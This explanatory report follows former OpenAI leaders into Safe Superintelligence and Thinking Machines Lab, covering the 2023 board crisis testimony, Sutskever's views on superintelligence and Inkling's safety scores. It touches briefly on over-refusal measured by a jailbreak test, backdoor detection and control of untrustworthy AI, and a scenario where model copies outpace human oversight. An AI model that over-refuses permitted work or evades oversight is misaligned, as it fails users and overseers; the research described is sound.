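# Former OpenAI staff at Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence

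## The November 2023 board crisis at OpenAI and what Sutskever and Murati later testified

Two former OpenAI leaders started artificial intelligence companies after leaving in 2024. Ilya Sutskever, once OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence, and Mira Murati, once its chief technology officer, co-founded Thinking Machines Lab. In November 2023, both contributed to the dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then to his return. In later sworn testimony about the episode, they spoke mostly about Altman's honesty and how he managed people, although it is often described as a fight over AI safety.

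OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders included Altman, Sutskever, Greg Brockman and Elon Musk. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 OpenAI added a for-profit arm to raise money from investors, but the nonprofit's board stayed in control and could dismiss the chief executive without asking the investors. The six board members in November 2023 were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three independent directors. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the policy researcher Helen Toner and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley.

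In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team, which Sutskever led with the researcher Jan Leike in addition to his existing role. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and values its makers intend. The team's task was to find out how to do that for superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Since people could not reliably check the work of such a system, the team planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a person and have it work on the problem. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured up to then, and gave it four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had resigned. Leike wrote at the time that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Murati worked more closely on those products. She joined in 2018, became chief technology officer in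 2022 and oversaw the development of ChatGPT.

### From dismissal to return

On Thursday 16 November 2023, Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). They announced the decision the next day, saying Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company within hours.

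Over the weekend hundreds of employees posted their support for Altman online. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire him and anyone who wanted to follow him. Murati, nominally in charge, was trying to get him back. Field counts 78 text messages between her and Altman over 14 hours, from Sunday evening to Monday morning. At about 2:30 a.m. Altman asked whether things looked "directionally good or bad", and Murati replied that they looked very bad. She told him that the directors wanted a new chief executive that night and that it would not be her. They chose Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming site Twitch.

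In a letter on Monday 20 November, staff threatened to leave for a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and Brockman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, according to *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026); Field puts the number above 750. Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he regretted his "participation in the board's actions". Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board, with D'Angelo the only director remaining from the old one.

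Murati's role in the dismissal was not public for months. In March 2024, the New York Times reporter Isaac (2024) posted that she had taken concerns about Altman's leadership to the board in the weeks before it fired him.

### Sutskever's memo

Much of the detail came out through a lawsuit that Musk filed in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's nonprofit mission. Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later founded a competitor. The case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026 and ended three weeks later, when an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

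Sutskever confirmed in his deposition on 1 October 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, who had asked him for supporting screenshots. He opened it by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. He thought the appropriate action was "termination". He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions go away. He also wrote a second memo, critical of Brockman.

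Most, and perhaps all, of the screenshots came from Murati, as did much of the narrative. Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up incubator that Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He based this on a conversation with Murati, who was relating what another executive, Brad Lightcap, had told her. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. Murati was also his source for an allegation about Brockman's exit from the payments company Stripe, and he did not ask Brockman about that because, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had fully believed Murati and had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". OpenAI's lawyer asked whether new facts had changed his view, and he said no. Some of his allegations also came from his own experience. He testified that Altman had told him and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting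 things about how the company would be run.

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. Reuters (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, reported from the trial that he spent about that long collecting evidence, which sounds more methodical than his account in the deposition. There he rejected the word "planning", because removal had not been feasible while most of the board was friendly with Altman. That changed after several directors left in quick succession. The request for screenshots came only after he had begun talking with the independent directors.

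Sutskever also described a proposal for OpenAI to merge with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, on the weekend after the dismissal. Anthropic would have taken over the leadership. He did not know which side had approached the other, but he recalled a call with Anthropic's Dario and Daniela Amodei. He said that he was "very unhappy about it" and that the other directors, especially Toner, were "a lot more supportive". Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately. This account is one participant's recollection, and he was hesitant on several points, but he confirmed at trial that the talks took place.

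Sutskever testified that he changed sides because he "thought that OpenAI would be destroyed," according to a deposition extract published in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026). He had expected employees not to feel strongly either way. When executives warned the board that the company would collapse without Altman, Toner replied, as he remembered it, that letting this happen could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but at that point his answer was "definitely" no. At trial he put his holding in OpenAI at about $7 billion. He testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity that weekend.

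### Murati's testimony

The jury saw Murati's recorded testimony on 6 May 2026. A lawyer asked whether, by the autumn of 2023, she had found Altman candid and truthful with her. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026) cites a reporter's post that she answered "not always" after a very long pause. She said yes when the lawyer asked whether Altman had undermined her as chief technology officer and whether he had pitted executives against one another. She said her main worry was that Altman told one person one thing and the next person the opposite.

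News reports conflict over whom Murati described as "creating chaos" among top executives. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) names Musk. Bensinger and Babu (2026), writing on the day of the testimony, name Altman, as does Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She almost certainly meant Altman. The Bloomberg line is an aside in a story about a different witness, six days later. Murati had complained to Altman in writing in September 2022 that "constant panic" over projects and people "generates chaos and churn", in a document that Field quotes at length. Sutskever also used the words "creating chaos" about Altman in his memo, in the passage that he took from Murati. Musk left the board in the year she arrived.

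Murati described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related", and it did not amount to wanting him gone. She said she had been asking him to lead with clarity and not to undermine her. After the board acted, she thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", and she repeated this in an interview in June 2026. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) summarises her as saying that after his return Altman kept putting off controversial decisions and telling people what they wanted to hear.

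Toner was scathing about the reversal. She testified that concerns from Murati and Sutskever had materially strengthened the board's own, and that Murati then seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her staff so. Toner said Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". By the time of the trial, Murati was running a competitor to OpenAI, but she had made much the same complaints in the 2022 document, before the crisis and before her company existed.

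### Altman's answer, and the case against the board

Altman testified on 12 May 2026 that he "was not trying to deceive the board" (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). He blamed the conflict on "misunderstandings", criticised how the directors had handled his removal, and called the events of 2023 an "incredible betrayal". When Musk's lawyer opened by asking if he was completely trustworthy, Altman said he believed so. Told that people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, he said he had heard people say that. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he disagreed with the testimony depicting him as dishonest. His denial was general and did not address most of the specific episodes.

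His criticism of the process is better supported, because his accusers also made it. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters". In his memo, he had suggested that the directors talk to certain colleagues, including the research executive Bob McGrew, but he did not know whether anyone had. Murati said the board had not followed "a process that could be trusted", and she pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Toner replied that Murati herself had "a pivotal role to play in legitimizing this decision". Both complaints can be right. The directors relied heavily on two executives who both signed a letter against them within days.

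### Where safety comes in

OpenAI said in March 2024 that an outside law firm's review had traced Sam Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety. However, OpenAI had commissioned the review, and the former director Shivon Zilis complained at trial that the firm never told the public what had really happened. In the popular account of November 2023, a cautious board opposed a hurried chief executive. Axios described the lawsuit in similar terms in *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, saying the central question was whether either man would put AI safety ahead of money and control.

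The sworn evidence on safety mostly involves OpenAI's deployment safety board, a panel that reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a model to skip this review. The model was GPT-4 Turbo, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. She checked with Jason Kwon, a senior company lawyer, and found that his account did not match Altman's. Asked whether Altman had told her the truth, she said no. Sutskever included the episode in his memo, relying on her screenshots. He conceded in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had supported or opposed it.

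McCauley's deposition has the most safety in it. A lawyer read her six incidents, and she agreed that each had weighed with the board:

- Altman's delay over adding an AI safety expert to the board
- his statement that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4
- his failure to disclose a test of GPT-4 in India that had gone ahead without review
- his failure to tell the board about ChatGPT before its release
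- his false report that McCauley wanted Toner off the board
- his claim that GPT-4 Turbo needed no safety review

Four of the six items directly involve safety. In five, the complaint is that Altman said something untrue or withheld information. None concerns the pace of research or the Superalignment team's share of computing power. The list came from the lawyer rather than McCauley, so it is little evidence of which items mattered most to her.

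The directors were not a united safety faction either. In October 2023 Toner had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. She later said that Altman responded by lying to other directors to push her out (Fortune, 2024). Sutskever, the one director whose job was alignment, thought publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a board member, and at one point supported asking her to leave.

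Honesty and safety were connected in this crisis because the nonprofit board existed to check the people building AGI, and it could do so only if they told it the truth. Toner learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. During the crisis, Murati texted Altman that the directors did not want his "hand on agi". Sutskever told the jury that the way Altman behaved did not help a company reach any "grand goal", and he counted building AGI safely as one. That was a judgement about who should be in charge, but he did not sound hopeful about the alternatives. He said in his deposition that whoever ends up running AGI will most likely be very good with power, and that choosing that person will be like "choosing between different politicians".

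Some employees had safety reasons for wanting Altman back. Rosie Campbell, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told the jury that she had supported his return because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

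## Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, 2024 to 2026

Sutskever stayed at OpenAI for six months after the crisis. On 14 May 2024 he announced on X that he was leaving. He called the company's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and said he was confident that it would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial" under Altman, Brockman, Murati and Pachocki. The only reason he gave for leaving was a new project that was "very personally meaningful" to him. He made no complaint like the one about shiny products that Leike, who had led the Superalignment team with him, published three days later.

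Journalists have since offered explanations for Sutskever's departure. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) describes an ideological clash in which Sutskever wanted to limit the models for safety and Altman wanted a profit-making company. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that he cited a "breakdown in communications" with Altman. Neither account matches his farewell post, and under oath he talked mainly about Altman's honesty. Safety may well have been one of his reasons, given that he next co-founded Safe Superintelligence, but he did not say so when he left.

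### The founding plan

On 19 June 2024 Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) with two co-founders, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Gross became chief executive. In its founding statement, SSI described itself as a "straight-shot" lab with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It said it would treat safety and capabilities as technical problems to work on "in tandem", and promised to advance capabilities as quickly as it could, provided that safety "always remains ahead". The founders did not explain how they would measure whether safety was ahead, or what they would do if it fell behind.

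"Straight-shot" meant that SSI's first product would be the safe superintelligence, and the company would "not do anything else up until then". OpenAI and its competitors, by contrast, sell each generation of models and use the income and attention to develop the next. Sutskever reasoned that a company with products on the market has to keep up with its competitors, which takes researchers' time and forces compromises. With nothing to sell, SSI could keep its safety work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

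GZERO Media's *What is "safe" superintelligence?* quotes Sutskever as saying that "safe" in the company's name means "safe like nuclear safety as opposed to safe as in 'trust and safety'". Trust and safety is internet companies' term for content moderation, so he had catastrophes in mind more than offensive chatbot answers.

The plan needed investors willing to wait. In September 2024 SSI raised $1 billion from Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, DST Global, SV Angel and NFDG, an investment partnership that Gross ran with Nat Friedman. The forecasting company FutureSearch puts SSI's valuation then at $5 billion. Nolan (2025) reported that by February 2025 SSI was in talks to raise more than $1 billion at a valuation of over $30 billion, though it still had no revenue. It eventually raised $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion.

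### Staff, and Gross's move to Meta

Of Sutskever's two co-founders, only Levy came from OpenAI. Fortune (2024) introduced Levy as an OpenAI colleague of Sutskever's and Gross as a former AI executive at Apple. Some later reports get this wrong, including SiliconANGLE's, which calls all three founders former OpenAI researchers. Globes put SSI's headcount at over 50 in August 2026, across offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. SSI does not publish a staff list, so other employees may also have come from OpenAI, but there is good public evidence only for Sutskever and Levy.

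In the first half of 2025, Meta tried to buy SSI. Sutskever refused, and Meta then hired Gross. In a message to staff and investors on 3 July, posted in SSI's *Updates* (2025), Sutskever wrote that Gross's time at the company had been winding down and had officially ended on 29 June. Sutskever was now chief executive, and the technical team would continue to report to him. Levy became president, a promotion from principal scientist according to Jackson (2025). In response to the takeover rumours, Sutskever wrote that he was flattered, but that SSI had the compute and the team and he wanted to see the work through.

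Sutskever was blunter in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Ilya Sutskever*. He said that SSI had been raising money at a $32 billion valuation when Meta made its offer, and that he said no while Gross, his co-founder, "in some sense said yes". He added that the move had given Gross a good deal of near-term liquidity. This is Sutskever's account, and Gross's friendly public farewell did not discuss money. Sutskever also said that nobody else from SSI had gone to Meta. Thinking Machines would lose several people to the company.

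### Why Sutskever thinks scaling is not enough

SSI has published no research, so outsiders know its ideas almost entirely from Sutskever's talks and interviews. He made the first part of his case in December 2024 at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in Vancouver.

In pre-training, the first stage of training a language model, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it taken from the internet. For several years companies had improved their models mainly by using bigger networks, more data and more computing power at this stage. Sutskever, who had worked on the GPT models that made the method famous, told the conference that pre-training as people knew it would "unquestionably end". His reason, according to the transcript in *Pre training Is Dead*, was that computing power keeps growing but "we have but one internet". He compared data to fossil fuel. He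 also expected future systems to reason and act as agents, and warned that this would make them less predictable, according to Maginative's *Ilya Sutskever Signals the End of Current AI Training Methods*.

He took the argument further with Patel a year later. He described the years from roughly 2012 to 2020 as an age of research, when people tried many things to see what worked, and those from 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. Companies liked scaling as a low-risk way to spend money, because a bigger model would reliably be a better one. Sutskever accepted that a further hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but doubted that it would transform everything, so he thought the field was going back to research, "just with big computers". He conceded that Google appeared to have found a way to get more out of pre-training for its Gemini models.

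His deeper complaint was about how models learn. He was puzzled that the models of 2025 did so well on hard tests while their economic impact lagged far behind. His example was a coding assistant that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. He thought one possible cause was reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns to repeat whatever scores well. Researchers choose those tasks, and if they want good results at launch, they may choose ones that resemble the published tests, probably without meaning to.

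He compared this to two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever said that current models are like the first student, only more so, and that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". Generalising means applying what one has learned to situations that the training did not cover.

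Sutskever accepted that evolution gives people a head start in sight and movement, which their ancestors relied on for hundreds of millions of years. A teenager who learns to drive in ten hours, for example, already has excellent vision. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, and people still learn them from few examples. He concluded that humans probably have a better way of learning in general. Patel pointed out that models already outperform the average person at mathematics and coding, but people could still learn these subjects more efficiently, which was Sutskever's claim.

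Part of the human advantage may be what machine learning researchers call a value function, an estimate of how well things are going before the final result is in. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take many thousands of steps on a problem and learn nothing until someone grades the answer. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, and a learner driver can sense driving badly without a teacher. Sutskever suggested that emotions partly serve as a value function in people. He described a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks. He thought a value function would mostly make training more efficient, and did not offer it as the whole answer to poor generalisation.

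He would not say what the answer was. He told Patel that he had "a lot of opinions" about it, but that it was one of the ideas people in the field no longer discuss freely. Outsiders therefore cannot test the most important step of the argument. Human learning shows that better learning is possible, but not that SSI knows how to build it. Sutskever also said that human neurons might do more computation than people think, which would make the task harder.

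### Can a smaller lab find the answer?

Patel's main practical objection was about computing power. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, became the standard only after people tested it at larger and larger scales. Patel asked how SSI, if it had 50 ideas, would know which one was the next transformer.

Sutskever answered with historical examples. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network he built with Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton, ran on two graphics processors. The transformer's inventors used no more than 64 in any experiment. These examples show that a good idea can start small, but they are weaker evidence that a lab can recognise one early, because both are ideas that turned out to work.

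Sutskever also argued that the funding gap between SSI, which had raised $3 billion by then, and its competitors was smaller than it looked, because they devoted much of their computing power to serving customers and much of their research effort to product features. Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever did not dispute the figure, but said that OpenAI's research was spread over more projects and that what mattered was how a company used its computers. He accepted that more computing power helps to build the very best system, but he believed SSI had enough to prove that its approach was correct.

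On how SSI would eventually make money, he said it was focusing on research and the answer "will reveal itself".

### From the straight shot to gradual release

When Patel asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence, Sutskever said "Maybe." He still saw merit in staying out of what he called the rat race, but the work might take a long time, and he now saw great value in having powerful AI out in the world for people to see. He thought reading an essay about what AI will be able to do was no substitute for watching an AI do it, and even most people who work on AI cannot really imagine the systems they are trying to build.

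Sutskever said he had changed his mind over the previous year. "I now place more importance on AI being deployed incrementally and in advance," he said, and he acknowledged that this might affect SSI's plans. This was a large concession, because the founding statement, which he had mainly written, presented isolation from the market as a safety measure. He was now saying that too much isolation also creates safety risks.

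Patel also argued that aircraft and the Linux operating system became more reliable mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them. He could not think of another field where engineers had made something safe mainly by thinking hard about it beforehand. Sutskever replied that even a straight shot would involve gradual release, and that the open question was what a company should release first.

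Sutskever described superintelligence as something like "a superintelligent 15-year-old", very able and eager but fairly ignorant. It would go out and learn to be a programmer or a doctor rather than start out knowing every job, so releasing it would include a period of trial and error. In 2025, he expected a system that could learn as well as a person, and then go beyond people, in 5 to 20 years, or between 2030 and 2045.

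Patel pointed out that this picture brings its own danger. Copies of one model could learn thousands of jobs at once and pool what they learned, which people cannot do. The model could then become superintelligent in effect even without recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to design, train and test better AI systems. Sutskever thought very rapid economic growth was possible, though he expected regulation and the size of the world to slow it down. His answer addressed the economic question better than the question of control. Gradual release gives people time to notice failures only if the system does not improve faster than they can respond.

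### Caring about sentient life

When asked how SSI would make all this go well, Sutskever first predicted how others would react as AI starts to feel powerful. He said companies would become much more paranoid about safety, fierce competitors would work together on it, and governments and the public would want to act. He regarded OpenAI and Anthropic's early cooperation on safety as a small first step.

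Sutskever thought the industry had fixed on self-improving AI for lack of other ideas, and that companies should instead build an AI "robustly aligned to care about sentient life specifically", meaning beings that can feel. He argued that this might be easier to achieve than an AI that cares about humans alone, because the AI would itself be sentient. He suggested that people feel some empathy for animals because the brain models others with the same circuits it uses to model itself, and that an AI might come to care about other beings in a similar way.

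Sutskever's argument rests on at least two large assumptions. One is that such an AI would be sentient, which he stated without defending. The other is that modelling another being with one's own circuits leads to caring about it. Human empathy for animals is patchy, as he admitted, and people who understand others well can use that understanding to exploit them.

Patel objected to the goal itself, arguing that there could eventually be trillions of AIs, which would make nearly all sentient beings artificial. An AI that cared about sentient life in general might then give humans very little weight, so the goal seemed a poor one for anyone who wants people to stay in charge. Sutskever conceded that it might not be the best criterion, but he wanted it on a short list of ideas for companies to consider when the time comes.

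He also said it would be "materially helpful" if somebody could cap the power of the most powerful superintelligence, perhaps through some kind of agreement, but he did not know how to do it. The worry is that a sufficiently powerful system could pursue even a sensible goal, such as care for sentient life, so single-mindedly that people would not like the results. A cap would limit the damage from a badly chosen goal, which makes it useful to someone unsure of the goal he has chosen. It would also need the cooperation of SSI's competitors, and he proposed no way to get it beyond expecting them to grow more frightened.

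Sutskever said that in the longer run, if everyone has an AI that earns money and argues politics on their behalf, people may stop taking part in decisions at all. His solution, which he said he did not like, was for people to become partly AI through an advanced brain implant, so that they would understand whatever the AI understood.

### Nvidia's investment and the missing model

On 27 July 2026, eight months after Sutskever told Patel that SSI had enough computing power to prove its ideas, the chip maker Nvidia (2026) announced a long-term partnership with SSI and an investment in it. Access to Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems would increase SSI's computing power "by an order of magnitude". it-daily's *Nvidia Pours Billions Into Safe Superintelligence* says SSI plans to reach that level within twelve months. Nvidia called the investment substantial but gave no sum. Reuters and Bloomberg,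 citing people familiar with the deal, put it at roughly $5 billion.

"We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said in the announcement. This fits what he had told Patel, since he had always accepted that scale helps once an idea works, and it implies that he thinks SSI now has such an idea. Nvidia said it had invested after getting "rare access" to SSI's closely guarded research, which is the closest thing to an outside check that anyone has reported. Nvidia is not a neutral judge, though, because it also sells the hardware. Globes expects SSI to spend much of the money on Nvidia's processors.

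On safety, the press release says only that SSI is pursuing "a powerful and robustly aligned artificial intelligence". It still describes SSI as a straight-shot lab with one product, so the official description did not yet reflect any change in the company's plans resulting from Sutskever's change of mind.

A few days later, it seemed SSI might release a model after all. 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) reports that Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides Management has invested in SSI, said on a podcast in early August that the company planned to release its first model that month. On 25 August, Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has also invested in SSI, posted that he had been trying a new model and that it would be the most important release of the year. He did not name the developer, but many people assumed it was SSI, and detailed claims about the model's design began to circulate.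 SSI does not appear to have confirmed any of these claims.

No release seems to have followed by early December 2026. Sutskever told Patel in 2025 that "you've got to be showing the thing", but a year later SSI had shown it only to investors. In August 2026, FutureSearch gave SSI an 8% chance of releasing or announcing anything before the end of the year. It thought the most likely outcome by the end of 2028, at 42%, was still nothing public. SSI has also published no safety research, no test results and no account of how it would decide that a system was safe enough to release.

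## Who left OpenAI for Thinking Machines Lab, and what the lab says about safety

Murati resigned from OpenAI on 25 September 2024, ten months after the board crisis. She told staff she wanted to "create the time and space to do my own exploration". She thanked Altman and Brockman, and did not mention safety or her complaints about Altman's management, which she had put in writing two years earlier and later repeated under oath.

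Two research leaders announced their departures the same day as Murati. Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, said it was time to take a break. Barret Zoph, the vice-president in charge of post-training (the stages that turn a pre-trained model into a usable assistant), called leaving a personal decision about the next phase of his career. Altman said the three had decided independently. Zoph later became chief technology officer at Thinking Machines Lab, and McGrew became an adviser there.

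Murati was raising money within a month, according to Veeravalli's *Thinking Machines Lab*, a profile published by the investment firm Contrary. People close to her said she had no clear product in mind at that stage and was concentrating on hiring researchers, especially from OpenAI. One former OpenAI employee explained the appeal: "People who like to do research are being forced to do product." This single anonymous remark sounds like Leike's complaint about shiny products, but it concerns the work researchers wanted to do, while Leike was worried about danger. Thinking Machines calls itself a "research and product company", so it never offered the escape from products that SSI did.

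Murati launched the company publicly on 18 February 2025. By then she had hired about 30 researchers, 20 of them from OpenAI, by Veeravalli's count. The press later reported 42 founding members. All six co-founders had worked at OpenAI.

### Schulman and Weng

John Schulman co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and led the work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method behind ChatGPT. When Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, OpenAI made him the scientific lead for its alignment work. He left for Anthropic less than three months later, on 5 August. He said he wanted to deepen his focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, alongside people "deeply engaged with the topics I'm most interested in".

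Schulman wrote that a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving, and that its leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area", but he thought Anthropic was the better place for him to do that work. Leike, who had also gone to Anthropic, had said in May that his team at OpenAI was struggling to get computing power. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Schulman may have seen things improve after May, or he may have been polite about a company he had helped to found.

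He stayed there for about six months. In February 2025 he confirmed that he had left for another opportunity, and he became chief scientist at Thinking Machines.

Lilian Weng had run the other half of OpenAI's safety work. She joined in 2018 and worked on robotics. After the release of GPT-4 in 2023, she built up the safety systems team, which dealt with models already in use and had more than 80 members by the time she left. She was a vice-president of research and safety when she announced in November 2024 that, after seven years, she was ready to "reset and explore something new". She became a co-founder of Thinking Machines.

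Schulman and Weng had both sat on the safety and security committee that OpenAI's board set up in May 2024, so Murati had hired two of the people most responsible for safety at OpenAI. Neither had publicly said they left because of OpenAI's safety record.

### The other recruits and the advisers

The remaining co-founders were Luke Metz and Andrew Tulloch. Metz, a research scientist who helped create ChatGPT, left OpenAI in October 2024. Tulloch had come to OpenAI from Meta. Veeravalli describes both as senior technical staff who worked on large-scale training infrastructure and evaluation systems.

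Thinking Machines' early team page listed many other former OpenAI staff. Sam Schoenholz had led OpenAI's reliable scaling team and the work to make GPT-4o more efficient. Jonathan Lachman, an operations executive, had been head of special projects. Christian Gibson had worked on the supercomputers that train OpenAI's largest models. None of the three seems to have published a reason for leaving.

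In April 2025 the company added two advisers, McGrew and Alec Radford. Radford was the lead author of the first GPT papers and had left OpenAI in December 2024 to do independent research.

### The commitments at launch

Thinking Machines Lab promised to contribute to AI safety in three ways. It would prevent misuse of the models it released while "maximizing users' freedom", share its methods for building safe systems with the industry, and help outside alignment researchers by publishing code, datasets and model specs, which set out how a model should behave. Data Phoenix reported the same commitments when the lab launched.

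The company called its approach "empirical and iterative". It expected to learn lessons for more capable systems from methods that work on present ones, such as red-teaming (having testers attack a model to find its failures) and monitoring after release. The launch commitments do not address the problem the Superalignment team worked on, that of systems too capable for people to check, and they do not require a model to pass any test before release.

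Thinking Machines has done some of what it promised for outside researchers. In October 2025 it released its first product, Tinker, a service for fine-tuning open-weights models. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples, and open-weights models are those whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, was among Tinker's first users. Veeravalli lists Redwood's work on detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers.

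Schulman also continued his alignment research. He co-wrote *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), led by Jifan Zhang. The researchers generated more than 300,000 requests, each forcing a model to trade off one legitimate value against another. They gave these to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and scored how strongly each answer favoured each value.

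The models diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases, and divergence was a good sign of problems in the specs. Where OpenAI's own models disagreed most, frequent violations of OpenAI's published spec were 5 to 13 times as common. Some principles contradicted each other. For example, OpenAI's instruction to assume that users have good intentions can conflict with its safety restrictions. Zhang and colleagues designed the requests to provoke conflict, so their figures do not show how often models run into such problems in ordinary use.

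### Many AIs with many values

In June 2026, Murati gave Bloomberg her first major interview in 18 months. *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026) reports her argument that the AI industry has too few structural checks. She had seen one such check fail at OpenAI in November 2023 and had contributed to its failure.

A month later her company, Thinking Machines Lab, published its own answer to concentrated power, which was to spread control of the models themselves. *The Future Worth Building Is Human* begins its argument with the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that central planning fails because useful knowledge is local, constantly changing and often impossible to write down. A chef or a shopkeeper knows things that no planner can collect, however intelligent. The company accepts that AI can make rapid progress on its own in chess and mathematics,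 where the goal is fixed and nothing relevant is hidden, but thinks most work is different.

It then makes the same case about values. A handful of companies now decide what values AI has, and Thinking Machines warns that any one place with that much influence, even a well-run one, is a target for people who want power. The danger grows if AI does most valuable work without people, because governments and companies that don't need people have less reason to care about them. Each lab also uses its previous model to produce training data and rewards for the next, so one model's character carries over to its successors and reaches everyone.

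Thinking Machines calls its alternative "decentralized alignment". People and organisations would own their models and train their own values into the weights, because a prompt changes a model's surface behaviour but not its deeper habits. The resulting AIs would disagree, compete and learn from one another.

This is a serious argument about whose values an AI should have, but it is much weaker on whether anyone can reliably give an AI the values they intend, the problem the Superalignment team was set up to solve. If the training method has a hidden flaw, every owner who uses it will have a flawed model. Sutskever also worries about concentrated power, but he wants a cap on the strongest systems and a goal that all of them share, while Thinking Machines would let owners choose the goals.

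Some owners will have bad goals. The company admits that people who can change a model deeply can make it harmful, and says it is researching ways to make models safer without taking away ownership. It also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because it sells tools for customising models. It openly presents this as an advantage, saying it earns more when its customers make their models distinctive.

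### What the Inkling tests measured

On 15 July 2026 Thinking Machines released Inkling, its first model trained from scratch, with open weights. Inkling accepts text, images and audio, and uses 41 billion of its 975 billion parameters at a time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes the model as a good base for customisation but says it is "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed".

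Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives Inkling's scores on two publicly available safety tests. StrongREJECT measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. FORTRESS uses prompts designed to trick a model into helping with serious crimes, including those involving weapons and political violence, along with harmless versions of the same prompts to check whether the model refuses too much. Higher scores are better in every column. The scores for Inkling-Small, a smaller version released on 30 July, come from the lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026).

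| Model | Weights | FORTRESS, adversarial | FORTRESS, harmless | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | open | 78.0% | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| Inkling-Small | open | 71.6% | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | open | 77.6% | 90.5% | 98.7% |
| GLM 5.2 | open | 71.3% | 90.0% | 98.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open | 36.0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | closed | 65.2% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | closed | 82.4% | 98.1% | 98.5% |
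| Claude Fable 5 | closed | 96.0% | 55.1% | 98.7% |

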